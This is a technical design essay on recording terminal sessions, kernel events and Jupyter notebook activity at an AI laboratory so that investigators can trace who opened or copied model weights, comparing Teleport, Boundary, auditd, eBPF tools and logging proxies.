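Teleport, the laboratory's access tool, can record sessions in an agent on the host or at its gateway, called the proxy. By default the agent records, because the traffic is encrypted from the laptop to the host and the proxy can't read it. The agent can save the recording on the host's disk and upload it when the session ends, or stream each event to Teleport's central server during the session. If the proxy records, it has to decrypt the connection, copy the text and open a second connection to the host.

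| Where the recorder runs | What it captures | Who could alter the recording | What happens when storage fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login shell on the host | Terminal text on that host | Anyone with root access to the host, until a copy leaves it | The journal may delete its oldest entries to make room |
| Agent that uploads afterwards | Terminal text on that host | Anyone with root access to the host, until the upload | The session ends or continues unrecorded, depending on policy |
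| Agent that streams | Terminal text on that host | Anyone with root access to the host, but only text that hasn't yet left | The session ends |
| Gateway | Connections that pass through the gateway | The gateway's administrators | Depends on the product; HashiCorp Boundary refuses new sessions, then closes open ones |

Root is the Linux account with full control over a machine. Red Hat calls tlog's recordings of root unreliable for audits because root can switch the recorder off, and root could do the same to any other recording agent on the host. Streaming recordings to another machine limits the damage, since an intruder who gains root on the host at 15:00 can't change what the agent sent at 14:55. Encrypting recordings before they reach the local disk, which Teleport also offers, makes them harder to alter before they are uploaded.

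Having root only on the login node does not give someone control of a gateway. Teleport nevertheless considers recording at its proxy less secure than recording on the host. The proxy normally holds no secrets, but in this mode an attacker with physical access to it could read client keys and everyone's decrypted traffic in its memory. Many setups also require agent forwarding, which lets the proxy use the user's SSH credentials to reach the host. A laboratory that records at a gateway has fewer machines to defend, but a break-in at any of them would expose far more than a break-in at a single host.

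The gateway also doesn't record connections that bypass it, so login nodes should refuse SSH connections from anywhere else. If Ruth connects from the login node to a compute node, her terminal output still passes through the gateway. Connections that begin inside the cluster don't, so the compute nodes need their own records.

Boundary, an access tool from HashiCorp, always records at a gateway, on machines it calls workers. HashiCorp's *Session recording* explains that a recording contains all the data that passes between the user and the host. A minute of simple terminal work takes around 20 KB. If all 400 people typed for eight hours, the day's recordings would total 3.84 GB. Sending a 50 MB file, however, produces a recording of about 50.1 MB, because the recording includes the file.

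At that ratio, copying 2 TB of weights through the gateway would create a 2 TB recording, as much data as everyone's terminal work produces in more than 500 days. The archive would then contain the model, and anyone who could open the original recording might be able to extract it. The laboratory should keep bulk copies off the gateway and send them through an approved transfer route, a service that moves weights between named places on a person's behalf and logs each move. Ruth's everyday role should use the Teleport role setting that turns off ordinary file copying over SSH.

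### When the recorder fails

A session recorder can fail when a disk fills up, a connection drops or a program crashes. The laboratory then has to either stop the session or let it continue unrecorded.

Teleport leaves this choice to the administrator. Under its `strict` setting, a failure such as a full disk ends the session immediately. Under `best_effort`, the session continues and recording stops. Separately, a session whose recording is being streamed ends if the agent can't deliver an event, so even a brief network fault can disconnect people. An agent that uploads recordings afterwards can keep working while Teleport's central server is down, and sends the recording once the server returns.

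When a Boundary worker runs low on disk space, it restricts sessions in stages so that nobody works unrecorded. According to HashiCorp's *Configure workers for session recording*, a worker with less than 500 MiB free accepts no new recorded sessions but lets existing ones continue. At 250 MiB, it forcibly closes those too. It becomes available again only at 625 MiB, which prevents it from switching repeatedly between available and unavailable near the limit. One researcher's large file transfer could therefore disconnect everyone else on the same worker, which is another reason to keep bulk copies off it.

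HashiCorp's *Building resiliency into Boundary session recording* defends this strictness on the grounds that if people can work unrecorded whenever the recorder breaks, an attacker has a reason to break it. Boundary reserves disk space at the start of each session so that it can still sign and close the recording file when the disk is full. After a crash, the worker checks its disk for unfinished SSH recordings and tries to complete them. HashiCorp's *Session recording recovery* describes checks that can detect a missing file or one that has changed since Boundary signed it.

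The argument against strictness is that faults are far more common than attacks. In a bug report that Red Hat handled in 2020, an error in a machine's host name settings kept tlog from starting, so the user couldn't log in. The reporter objected that this could happen to the root account, which an administrator would need to fix the error. A working recorder can also break other software. Cendio's *Client hangs if user has tlog session logging enabled* describes a remote desktop program that logged in over SSH and waited for a reply on the channel for error messages. Tlog had merged that channel with normal output, so the reply never came and the program hung. Before recording all 400 accounts, the laboratory should test the recorder with every tool that logs in automatically.

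The laboratory can set the everyday role to `best_effort`, with an immediate alert when recording stops, and the role that opens the weights to `strict`. Where a person's roles conflict, Teleport applies the less permissive setting, so Ruth's sessions become strict when she receives a grant. On average, about two accounts hold a grant at any moment, so a failed recorder would interrupt about two people. Everyone else could keep working, and the storage system's logs and the operating system's own records would cover part of the gap. The emergency credentials in the safes must work without the recorder, but the second key holder can stay and watch the session.

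### What a supercomputing center found

The best public evidence on terminal recording comes from NERSC, the main open-science computing center of the US Department of Energy's Office of Science. Like an AI laboratory, NERSC has to let thousands of researchers run their own programs on expensive shared machines. Its security staff used to catch intruders by reading logins as they crossed the network, but they could no longer do this after researchers moved to SSH, which encrypts the traffic.

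NERSC modified the SSH server itself, which handles each session's text unencrypted. *Instrumented SSH* (Campbell and Lant, 2009) describes how the server copies the text and sends it to a separate analysis machine, where the intrusion detection program Bro (now Zeek) compares it with patterns typical of attackers. An intruder who took over a login node couldn't erase what the server had already sent. Campbell's *Local System Security via SSHD Instrumentation* reports that by 2011 the system covered about 350 machines, 4,000 users and 52,000 logins a day. The system had exposed around three dozen stolen accounts since 2009, on the order of one for every million logins, which is too rare for any team to have found them by watching replays.

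In March 2009, two intruders used a researcher's account to look for a way to take over the cluster. The ordinary accounting records, which list the programs each person runs, contained nothing suspicious. Bro raised its first alert when one of them typed a command to stop the shell from saving its history, which researchers almost never do. More alerts followed when they opened the source code of a known attack tool in an editor. The two shared a terminal and typed messages to each other in it, so NERSC also recorded their arguments about technique and their plans for a cigarette break. They logged in to 19 machines but never gained root access.

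At first, the modified server missed sessions in which someone started a shell over SSH without requesting a terminal, as attackers often did. Campbell and Lant found the gap and extended the recording to cover these sessions.

Recording slowed a set of 13 commands by only 0.6 percent, from 42.78 to 43.03 seconds, and Campbell measured no significant slowdown when copying files of about 100 MB. The effect is small partly because the server doesn't record everything. In a terminal, it stops copying output after 15 lines or 64 KB until the user types again. Outside a terminal, it samples the first 1,024 bytes and stops if they look like binary data. NERSC's archive would never fill up with model weights, as Boundary's could, but it might lack the end of a long listing that an investigator wanted to read.

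NERSC records keystrokes as well as output. It can filter out passwords by discarding whatever a user types after a prompt such as "Password:", but tells users that this isn't fully reliable. It also warns them that it records sessions they open from NERSC to other institutions. Before introducing the system, NERSC included each major staff group in the design and code review and announced the change at user meetings. An AI laboratory would benefit from doing the same, since researchers who discover a recorder by accident are likely to suspect bad motives.

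Campbell called these results closer to an anecdote than a test, because there was no control group. More important for an AI laboratory, his cases involve outsiders with stolen accounts, who were detected because they did things scientists don't do. If Ruth wanted to steal the model, she could type the same copy command she types every Tuesday, and no pattern of this kind would match it. Her recording would be useful mainly after something else had raised suspicion.

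NERSC also chose to lose data rather than interrupt a user. If the connection to the analysis machine fails and can't be restored, the server discards the text and the session continues. This suits NERSC's approach to security, which *Experiences with High Performance Intrusion Detection in the HPC Environment* (Mellander and Campbell, 2011) describes as presuming that hackers will get hold of credentials and relying on a rapid response instead of restrictions set in advance. A fast response could remove an intruder at NERSC before they did much harm, but no response can retrieve model weights once someone has copied them, so an AI laboratory has reason to be stricter in sessions that can open the weights.

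### What the recording leaves out

Suppose Ruth runs the conversion from her terminal. The recording shows the command that started the script, a progress bar and a new prompt four minutes later. If the script had also written a second copy of the weights to another directory, the screen would have looked the same. A terminal recording contains what a program printed, which may not reflect what it did. The missing information is in the script, if the laboratory keeps the exact version that ran, and in the operating system's log of the files the script opened. Teleport documents this limitation and recommends its kernel-based recording to anyone who needs more than the screen.

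Ruth's recording also omits work that continues after she disconnects. If she leaves a program running in tmux, the recording covers it only while it is on her screen. When she reconnects in the morning, tmux displays the latest screenful, and output that scrolled past overnight may not be in any recording. The operating system's log can show which commands ran, but not their output.

Some actions never produce terminal text, including Ruth's work in her notebook and editor and anything her batch jobs do. Boundary stores file transfers made over SSH, but its player has nothing to show for them because SSH sends the data without displaying it. When someone uses SSH to run a single command without opening a shell, the player may show the output but not the command.

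## Logging commands, files and connections in the kernel

A script can copy weights without printing anything, but it must still make system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Starting a program, opening a file and connecting to another machine each require one. A log of the right system calls therefore shows what the script did. Its separate entries are also much easier for software to search than a replay of a screen.

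Linux has two main ways to log commands, file access and connections. auditd, the standard service, writes selected system calls to a file. eBPF, which several newer tools use, runs small programs inside the kernel that are checked before they run.

### From a rule to a readable entry

auditd logs little until an administrator gives it rules. This one logs every program that a person starts:

```
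-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset -k program-start
```

The first part, `always,exit`, creates an entry whenever a matching system call finishes, so the entry can include whether the call succeeded. `execve` and `execveat` are the system calls that start programs. `b64` limits the rule to 64-bit programs, and a second copy with `b32` covers 32-bit programs. `auid` is the login ID, the number that Linux attaches to a person's processes at login. People's accounts in this laboratory start at 1000. The `unset` condition excludes background services, which have no login ID. The last part is a label to search for later.

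Suppose Ruth logs in under her own account, number 1047, and then switches to a shared account called `convert`, number 2001, which can read the weights. Her script runs `cp` to copy the converted files to a scratch directory. auditd writes several records, of which these two, with some fields left out, are the most useful:

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1796134320.118:90417): arch=c000003e syscall=59 success=yes
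  ppid=41877 pid=41902 auid=1047 uid=2001 tty=pts3 ses=612 exe="/usr/bin/cp" key="program-start"
type=EXECVE msg=audit(1796134320.118:90417): argc=4 a0="cp" a1="-r"
  a2="/weights/main/step48000-16bit" a3="/scratch/ruth"
```

Both records have the same timestamp and serial number, 90417, because they describe one event. System call 59 is `execve`. The `ppid` field gives the process that started `cp`, so a search for 41877 leads back to the script. auditd's search tool, ausearch, can translate the numbers into names and dates. Condensed to one line, the result is:

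```
2026-12-01 14:12:00 UTC  login=ruth  account=convert  session=612  cp -r /weights/main/step48000-16bit /scratch/ruth
```

The login ID lets an investigator trace this entry to a person. Red Hat's *Auditing the system* explains that every process a person starts inherits this ID, even after the person switches accounts. The ordinary user ID (`uid`) would identify only the `convert` account, which several people use.

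A second rule can log each time someone opens a file in the weights directory:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/weights -F perm=r -k weights-open
```

Auditd also logs failed attempts, which would show whether any of the 340 people without permission had tried to open the files. It doesn't log how much anyone read. According to Ubuntu's manual for auditctl, the program that loads these rules, this kind of rule leaves out the read and write calls because they would overwhelm the log. If Ruth's script reads a full checkpoint of 1,024 files, auditd logs at least 1,024 openings, but the number of bytes read has to come from the storage system's log.

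### Why a correct rule may log nothing

Many Linux systems come with a rule that makes every new process skip auditing, to save a little time. Until the administrator removes it, the two rules above have no effect.

*audit.rules(7)*, the Linux manual page on rule syntax, warns that a directory rule stops at any mount point below the directory, where Linux attaches another file system. Cluster nodes usually access shared storage through mount points, so a rule for `/weights` could miss a separate file system at `/weights/main`. The administrator can write a rule for each mounted file system or use an auditctl option that extends the first rule to them.

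Programs can also submit file operations in batches through io_uring, a newer interface. These operations have a separate filter in auditd, so the rule about opening weights needs a second version for io_uring. The `unset` condition that excludes background services would also exclude any batch job that has lost its login ID, so the compute nodes need a version without that condition.

The quickest way to find such errors is to put a harmless test file in each weights directory, open it once a day from every type of node, and raise an alert if the entry doesn't reach the log server.

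### Teleport's enhanced recording

auditd identifies Ruth but has no connection to the laboratory's access tool. Teleport's enhanced recording adds one. In Jones (2020), in *BPF to transform SSH Sessions to Structured Event*, the company explained that it had ruled out Linux auditing because of its effect on performance and chosen eBPF. Before the kernel runs an eBPF program, it checks that the program will finish and will use memory safely, so a faulty one is unlikely to crash the machine. Teleport uses three, which log program starts, file openings and outgoing TCP connections.

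To match these events to a session, Teleport uses a cgroup, a numbered group of Linux processes. When Ruth opens a session, Teleport puts the session's first process in a new cgroup, and every program she starts from it joins that cgroup. Each eBPF event includes the cgroup's number, which Teleport replaces or supplements with the session's identifier and Ruth's Teleport user name. An investigator could then go straight from the `cp` event at 14:12 to the same minute of the terminal recording.

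According to Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF*, enhanced recording currently requires Linux 5.8 or later, and an administrator has to turn it on for each host. By default, it logs commands and connections but not file openings, which Teleport calls `disk` events. This laboratory should also log file openings for the role that can open the weights.

When a session ends, Teleport emits an event that records whether enhanced recording was on. Checking this automatically is useful but may not be enough. Teleport's release notes for version 18.8.3 list a fix for a bug that stopped hosts from producing enhanced recording events when the proxy was recording sessions. An alert for any interactive session that has terminal text but no command events would catch such a fault.

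Work that a person hands to a background service, such as a scheduled task, may fall outside the session's cgroup. The auditd rules cover the whole machine, so it makes sense to run both on login nodes.

### Tetragon, Falco and containers

Jobs on compute nodes often run outside any Teleport session, so recording them requires a tool that covers every process. Tetragon and Falco are widely used open-source options. With Tetragon, an administrator writes a policy that lists the kernel events to record and can limit the policy to certain programs or containers. Tetragon turns the policy into eBPF programs and can label each event with the name of its Kubernetes pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs a job's containers. Falco compares system calls with a set of rules and raises an alert when one matches, for example if a shell starts inside a training container.

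Containers on the same machine share a kernel, but each normally has its own cgroup. An investigator can therefore use the cgroup ID in an event to identify the container and its job, then find who submitted the job in the scheduler's records.

A tool can pick out one container's events before its eBPF program runs, inside the program, or afterwards. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* by running two identical containers and recording only one. In a test that started 50,000 programs, attaching the eBPF program directly to the container's cgroup added 0.45 percent to CPU time. Checking the cgroup inside the program added 0.85 percent, and discarding the other container's events afterwards added 1.66 percent.

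The method with the least overhead needs Linux 6.0 and works only at the kernel's security hooks, the points where the kernel decides whether to allow an operation. eBPF can use these hooks from Linux 5.7, and simpler eBPF logging of system calls works from version 4.7. The only kernels older than 6.0 that still have long-term support, 5.10 and 5.15, lose it in December 2026, so version requirements should soon stop being an obstacle.

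The security hooks also give more reliable file names. Houssel and colleagues found that 69 percent of Linux system calls take at least one argument as a pointer to the program's own memory, which the program can change after a logging tool has read it. The kernel has made its own copy by the time it reaches a security hook, so a Tetragon policy for the weights directory should use these hooks.

### How many events get lost

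All of these tools put events in a queue in memory, and a separate program empties it. If events arrive faster than that program can handle them, the tool must either discard events or make other programs wait. Three research groups have measured how often this happens.

In *eAudit* (2024), Sekar, Kimm and Aich configured existing tools to log about 80 system calls, including every read and write, and ran test programs that made a known number of calls. They then built eAudit, an eBPF recorder that stores events compactly, collects them in a small buffer for each processor core, and sends the most important ones first.

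*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examines how a process that makes a huge number of system calls affects the logging of other processes' events. It proposes NoDrop, which makes each thread stop and process its own events when its buffer fills, so a busy program slows itself down instead of displacing other programs' records.

| Test | Tool | Events lost |
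|---|---|---|
| Sekar and colleagues, simulated mail server | Sysdig | About 60% |
| Same test | Tetragon and Tracee | About 90% |
| Same test | eAudit | None |
| Jiang and colleagues, one very busy process, 1 core | Sysdig | 31–33% |
| Same test, 32 cores | Sysdig | More than 98% |
| Same test, 1 or 32 cores | NoDrop | None |
| Houssel and colleagues, network, file and process tests | SPADE, which uses auditd | 91–99% |
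| Same tests | eAudit | None |

Sysdig and Tracee are general tools for recording system calls, much like Tetragon. Sysdig lost more events with more cores because they produced more events, but a single thread still had to read them all.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether such losses could hide a break-in. They kept one web application busy and then simulated an intrusion through another on the same server. In 120 attempts, auditd never recorded the intruder's connection, Sysdig missed it at least 115 times, and NoDrop recorded it every time.

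Sekar and colleagues found that auditd lost no events, but it made the test programs five to eight times slower. Jiang and colleagues found that it lost nearly all events once the busy process reached 1 percent of its top speed. The queue settings probably explain much of the difference, because auditd can either make programs wait for space or discard their events. It can't log every system call on a busy machine without slowing the programs down.

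These tests recorded every read and write, which usually make up most system calls, while this laboratory wants to record only when someone starts a program, opens a weights file or makes an outgoing connection. If each of its 400 people starts 10,000 programs a day, directly or through scripts, and each start takes 2 KB to log, program starts will produce 8 GB of logs a day across the laboratory. Sekar and colleagues estimated that Sysdig's full logging would produce over 400 GB a day on a single machine.

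Short bursts can still fill the queue. Elastic's *Linux detection engineering with Auditd* gives a typical limit of 8,192 records. Each program start produces at least five, so the queue holds records for about 1,600 starts, and compiling a large program can involve many more. auditd counts lost records, and the laboratory should raise an alert whenever the count increases. Raising the limit requires only some extra memory, but the administrator should do it before locking the configuration, because changing it afterwards requires a reboot.

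eAudit and NoDrop show that a recorder can keep everything at a tolerable cost. eAudit itself used 3.1 percent as much CPU time as the programs it recorded, on average, and made them 18 percent slower, or 5.8 percent without three tests designed to produce as many system calls as possible. NoDrop added an average of 6.58 percent to applications' overhead compared with ordinary Linux. But these are research systems, and Houssel and colleagues list eAudit as no longer maintained. Most laboratories will be better off with a maintained tool and a short list of events.

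### What logging might cost a training run

The tests above used web servers, file operations and compilers, so they don't directly show how logging would affect GPU training. On programs that mainly calculate and make few system calls, Jiang and colleagues measured an average overhead below 2 percent for both Sysdig and NoDrop. This is encouraging because training also mostly calculates, although it has to load data too.

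The closest evidence from real training is *SysOM-AI* (2026), which describes a system that uses eBPF to monitor production training jobs continuously, including the timing of GPU work and of communication between GPUs, with less than 0.4 percent overhead. This shows that eBPF can run throughout a large training job. But the system looks for performance problems, which can often be found from samples. A security log can't rely on sampling because it could miss the one file opening that matters.

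Average overhead on a single node can also understate how much logging slows a training run. In most large runs, the GPUs exchange results at every step, and all of them wait for the slowest. Suppose the laboratory's 1,024 GPUs are in 128 nodes, and logging delays each node by 50 milliseconds in a random 1 percent of steps. The chance that at least one node is late in a given step is 1 − 0.99^128, or about 72 percent. If a step normally takes five seconds, logging slows the run by 0.72 percent, although a test on a single node would have shown a slowdown of only 0.01 percent.

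auditd's waiting period could cause much longer delays. With the typical settings that Elastic describes, a program that needs to log an event when the queue is full may wait up to a minute. One such wait on one node would leave all 1,024 GPUs idle, at a cost of about $34 if a GPU-hour costs $2. That is trivial once, but a node whose queue kept filling could badly slow the run.

The laboratory should test logging on a full-size job, turning logging on and off for an hour at a time and comparing the slowest step times as well as the average. Giving the logging program its own processor core may help, since Jiang and colleagues found that Sysdig interfered less when the machine had spare cores.

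### Login nodes and compute nodes

Unusual events stand out more on compute nodes, where a training job does much the same thing for weeks, than on login nodes, where people do unpredictable things. But delays matter more on compute nodes because they waste expensive computing time, while a short delay on a login node only annoys the user.

| | Login nodes | Compute nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Program starts | All that people start, with login ID and Teleport session | All, including those without a login ID, with the job's cgroup |
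| File openings | Everything in the weights directories | Everything in the weights directories |
| Connections | All outgoing connections | Connections to addresses outside the cluster |
| Reads and writes | Leave to the storage system's log | Leave to the storage system's log |
| When the queue is full | Programs wait briefly, then auditd discards events and raises an alert | The tool discards events at once and raises an alert |

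Logging every time a weights file is opened on a compute node produces relatively few records. A training run that saves a checkpoint of 1,024 files every four hours opens only about 6,000 files a day to do so. Connections between compute nodes are far more numerous and are little help in detecting theft. Much of the data that GPUs exchange travels directly between the machines' memory without passing through the kernel's network software. Kernel logs miss this traffic, so the laboratory has to make sure that the internal network carrying it has no route to the outside.

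auditd can also stop the whole machine when it can't log. Ubuntu's manual suggests this setting for secure environments, and Red Hat recommends halting the machine or restricting it to an administrator when the log's disk is full. On a training node, that would turn a full disk into a failed run. I would use the strict settings only on the few nodes where people with a grant work on weights interactively, and rely on alerts elsewhere.

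### What these logs lack

A Python process that is already running can open a checkpoint, change the numbers in memory and send them to another machine without starting another program. The program-start rule records only that Python started, perhaps days earlier. The file and connection rules record two more events with the same process number, but they don't show that the data sent was the data read. The storage system and the network can show how much data the process read and sent. If it read 2 TB at 14:05 and sent 2 TB at 17:00, it probably sent what it had read. To see what code ran, the laboratory needs a record from the notebook server or a saved copy of the script.

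General system-tracing tools such as Sysdig also don't capture GPU use or events inside the training software, according to *eACGM* (2025), which describes a monitoring system for machine learning. A log entry can therefore show that a job opened the weights, but not whether it was evaluating the model or converting it.

Root access is a more serious weakness, as it is for terminal recordings. auditd can lock its rules until the next reboot, and it logs and refuses any attempt to change them. Another setting prevents anyone from changing a login ID once Linux has assigned it, although this causes problems in some containers. With both settings on, an unexpected reboot is a reason to investigate. But root can still tamper with the kernel or the logging program, so these events should go straight to the separate log server used for terminal recordings, which node administrators shouldn't manage.

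Even then, the most recent events are vulnerable while they wait in memory. When Sekar and colleagues stopped their test programs at random moments, auditd still had roughly 80,000 records to write. They estimated that Sysdig needed 35 to 188 milliseconds to clear its backlog and that eAudit needed about one millisecond. These figures come from full logging under heavy load, so logging with a short list of rules should leave a much smaller backlog.

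A crash can also destroy events that haven't yet left the machine. Teleport 19 reduces this risk by keeping events on the host's disk until its central server has received them, and it encrypts them there if the laboratory has turned on encryption for session recordings. Every node should also send the log server a regular test event, and the server should raise an alert when one doesn't arrive. Otherwise, a node whose logging has stopped looks the same as a node where nothing is happening.

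## Recording work done in Jupyter notebooks

Terminal recordings and logs of program starts can both miss what Ruth does in a notebook. To find out what she did, the laboratory has to record the code as it passes through Jupyter and connect it to the files that Linux opened.

### From the browser to Python and back

A notebook is divided into cells, each containing code or notes. Ruth's browser connects to a Jupyter server on a compute node. The server normally runs under her own account, as *Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services* (2018) explains, so it can open any file that she can. The server passes her code to a separate Python process, which Jupyter calls a kernel. This kernel is an ordinary program, unrelated to the Linux kernel.

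Project Jupyter's *Messaging in Jupyter* defines the messages that these programs exchange. When Ruth runs a cell, her browser sends the server an `execute_request` message containing the code, over a connection that stays open while she works. The server forwards the message to the Python process, which broadcasts a copy of the code to every connected client and then runs it. The process also broadcasts any text, plots or errors, and sends a reply indicating whether the cell succeeded or failed. The server forwards these messages to the browser, which shows the results under the cell.

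| Step | Record that exists by default | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The browser connects to the server | A line in the web log of a server started by JupyterHub, with Ruth's name and the Python process's ID | Everything sent over the connection afterwards |
| The server forwards the code | None | The code |
| Python runs the code | A history file in Ruth's home directory | The results, and protection against Ruth changing the file |
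| The results return to the browser | None until someone saves the notebook | Deleted cells and earlier versions of the others |

In 2023, an operator posted lines from such a web log in the forum thread *Audit user activity* because the security team couldn't see what people were running. The lines contained web addresses, user names and response times, but no code. Another operator reported in *Auditing in jupyterhub* that they had tried Jupyter's telemetry and found it too general to audit Python commands.

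Phuong Cao of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois has studied this gap. According to *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024), nobody had built a security monitoring system specifically for Jupyter, and Jupyter's own logs were mostly for diagnosing usability and performance problems. Monitoring network traffic is a poor substitute because Jupyter encrypts its traffic and the message format changes quickly. Even Zeek, the program NERSC used to analyze its SSH sessions, has difficulty analyzing this traffic.

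Cao proposed building two tools into Jupyter itself. One would run inside the Python process and log users' commands, and the other would monitor the network for intruders posing as legitimate users. Cao suggested NERSC's modified SSH server as one model, and warned that monitoring could slow scientific work too much. In a talk that November, Cao still listed auditing the Python process and interpreting Jupyter's network messages as research problems. Cao makes a good case that the gap exists, but doesn't show how well either tool would perform.

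Later research suggests that detailed recording is practical. *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time* (2025) describes a browser plugin that reports when someone creates, deletes or runs a cell, and a tool that can rerun the notebook from the resulting log. The plugin was made for studying how people program, and participants activated it themselves, whereas a security team needs a recorder that doesn't depend on the user's cooperation.

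### JupyterHub as the entrance

JupyterHub lets many people sign in and start their own Jupyter servers. If it is the only way to reach a notebook, the laboratory can require the same hardware key and roles as for SSH. JupyterHub can also log each server it starts or stops, with the user's name, once an administrator chooses where to send these events. Project Jupyter's *JupyterHub server events* states that the log covers only successful actions that JupyterHub itself performs. If a node crash kills a server, the laboratory has to get the end time from the job scheduler's records.

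Just-in-time access needs a firm end time, which Jupyter's own limits don't provide. Project Jupyter's *Config file and command line options* lists settings that shut down idle Python processes, but they are off by default. Even when an administrator turns them on, they normally leave a process running if it is busy or has a browser connected. Ruth's process could therefore keep weights in memory long after her access expired at 18:00.

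JupyterHub should instead start the notebook as a scheduler job that ends when her access does. If she opens it at 14:26, the job gets a time limit of 3 hours and 34 minutes, and the scheduler ends the Python process at 18:00.

A service that can start programs as any user is a valuable target for attackers. The San Diego Supercomputer Center doesn't allow JupyterHub to run as root on a login node with thousands of accounts, according to Thomas, Kandes and colleagues (2025) in *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks*. *MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (2017) describes using an existing web portal instead. The portal started each notebook as a job under the account of the person who signed in, so the staff didn't have to track security fixes for another privileged service. The invented laboratory can run JupyterHub on a separate machine and limit its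 privileges to submitting and stopping notebook jobs.

### Jupyter's own events

Jupyter servers have an event system too. Project Jupyter's *Make kernel_id as a conditional optional field*, a proposed correction to the format, shows that an event about a Python process records the action (start, interrupt, restart or shutdown), the process's ID, and whether the action succeeded. The event has no field for code. The server's source code also includes events for file actions, such as renaming and deleting.

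These events take almost no resources to collect, and they help match each process to its notebook. An administrator turns them on in a configuration file. But each person's server also reads settings from their home directory, so the laboratory can't assume its own settings will stay in force.

### Logging the code in each cell

In 2017 Hussein Elgridly was setting up Jupyter for people who worked with US federal data, and auditors wanted to know what those people were doing. A Jupyter developer replied in *Logging all notebook activity sent to the kernel* (Elgridly, 2017) that no setting logged users' code, but suggested two places to capture it.

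One option was to connect a second client to each Python process and save the code that the process broadcasts. This requires detecting every new process, and it misses requests marked `silent`, which the process doesn't broadcast. The other option was to have the server log messages as it forwards them. That captures silent requests, but not messages from a client that connects directly to the Python process.

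The server option has since become easier, because an administrator can now replace the component that forwards messages by changing a setting, without modifying Jupyter. But the replacement would still run under Ruth's account. One participant in *Audit user activity* pointed out that a log made under the user's account isn't suitable for audits, because the user may be able to change the code that produces it.

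I would put the logger in a proxy, a separate machine between the browsers and the Jupyter servers, which only security staff can administer. An operator in *Implementing Audit Logging* had a similar idea. The proxy decrypts the traffic, copies each message to the log server and forwards it. It should log all message types, because sliders and other interactive controls can run Python code without an `execute_request`. It should also add the name the person signed in with, since the name inside the message comes from the browser.

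If 400 people each run 200 cells a day and each message takes 2 KB, the code takes up 160 MB a day. Saving results that average 100 KB would add 8 GB. Storage is therefore cheap, and most of the effort goes into maintaining the proxy as Jupyter changes. The laboratory could save all the code but only the size of each result, which would keep most plots and model data out of the archive.

A message log doesn't contain code that a cell calls from another file. If Ruth runs `tools.prepare()`, the log contains only that call, and an investigator needs the saved version of the file to see what the function does. A logged message also doesn't prove that Ruth wrote the code. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) describes a vulnerability in JupyterLab, the usual browser interface, that let an attacker run a script in the browser of anyone who opened a malicious notebook. Such a script could send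 code under Ruth's name, so the investigator should check where the notebook came from before accusing her.

| Method | What it captures | Main cost | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry through JupyterHub | Who started a server, and when | Protecting a privileged service | JupyterHub's administrators |
| Jupyter's events | Process starts and stops, and some file actions | Very little | The person running the server |
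| Message log in the server | The code in each cell | Writing and maintaining the logger | The person running the server |
| Message log in a proxy | The code in each cell | The same, plus protecting the proxy | The proxy's administrators |
| File-open logging in Linux | Weights files that any code opens | A small delay on the node | Anyone with root access to the node |

The laboratory should at least require engineers to run notebooks through JupyterHub and record which files each process opens on every node. The proxy is most worthwhile for notebooks that can open the weights, because without it an investigator would know which file Ruth's process opened but not why.

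### One cell in six logs

At 14:31 on Tuesday, Ruth runs this cell, which uses the PyTorch library to load a 5 GB file of weights and measure how much the values in one layer vary:

```
part = torch.load("/weights/main/step48000-16bit/part-007.pt")
part["layer12.weight"].std()
```

With all the methods in place, the logs contain these lines, shortened here:

```
JupyterHub     14:26:01  action=start  username=ruth  servername=weights
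Program start  14:26:09  pid=52210  account=ruth  python3 -m ipykernel_launcher -f kernel-5c1e07ab.json
Jupyter event  14:26:09  action=start  kernel_id=5c1e07ab  status=success
Web log        14:26:10  101 GET /user/ruth/api/kernels/5c1e07ab/channels
Message log    14:31:07  user=ruth  kernel_id=5c1e07ab  execute_request  code='part = torch.load("/weights/main/...'
File opening   14:31:07  pid=52210  login=unset  account=ruth  /weights/main/step48000-16bit/part-007.pt
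```

Only the last two lines date from when Ruth ran the cell. The message log records the Python process under its Jupyter ID, 5c1e07ab, and the Linux log records it under its process number, 52210. The program-start entry links the two identifiers, because Jupyter by default puts the Jupyter ID in the name of a connection file that it gives to the new process. Without that entry, an investigator would have to match the cell to the file by time, which is unreliable if she has several notebooks open.

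The login ID is unset because the scheduler started the server and Ruth never logged in to that node, but the account name still identifies her. If the job had run under a shared account, the investigator would need the scheduler's record of who requested it. The storage system's log also shows the amount read, 5 GB.

Suppose that at 15:10 Ruth runs another cell that writes `part` to a scratch directory. The data is already in memory, so Python doesn't open the weights file again, and a rule that covers only `/weights` logs nothing. The message log contains the command, and the storage log contains a 5 GB write.

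### The built-in terminal and the download button

JupyterLab includes a terminal that reaches the compute node through the browser connection instead of SSH, so Teleport's SSH recording doesn't cover it. An administrator can turn the terminal off, but Project Jupyter warns that this alone doesn't make the server more secure, because notebook code can do anything a terminal can. Turning it off is still useful, since most people will then use SSH, which is recorded. If researchers need the terminal, the laboratory could configure it to start tlog's recorder as its shell, after testing that the recorder works without a normal login.

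The operating system's log should cover both the terminal and any commands that a notebook cell starts. On Kubernetes, the Security Profiles Operator can log program names, arguments and user IDs inside a pod, according to CNCF's *Auditing user activity in pods and nodes with the Security Profiles Operator* (2025). Such tools need testing with Jupyter. In the thread *Audit user activity*, an operator found that auditd recorded nothing from the Jupyter terminal when it ran inside the container. On the host, it recorded the commands, but the operator couldn't tell which container they came from. Sysdig named the containers but seemed to miss commands started from notebook cells. Nobody in the thread established why, so the laboratory should run a harmless command from both the terminal and a notebook cell each day and check that both are logged.

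JupyterLab's file browser can also download files to a laptop. The web log shows the file's address and who requested it, but the posted lines don't include its size. Administrators can restrict the file browser to a directory that contains no weights, and replace or remove the component that serves raw files. These measures don't cover a copy someone has put in an allowed directory, or numbers a cell prints on the page.

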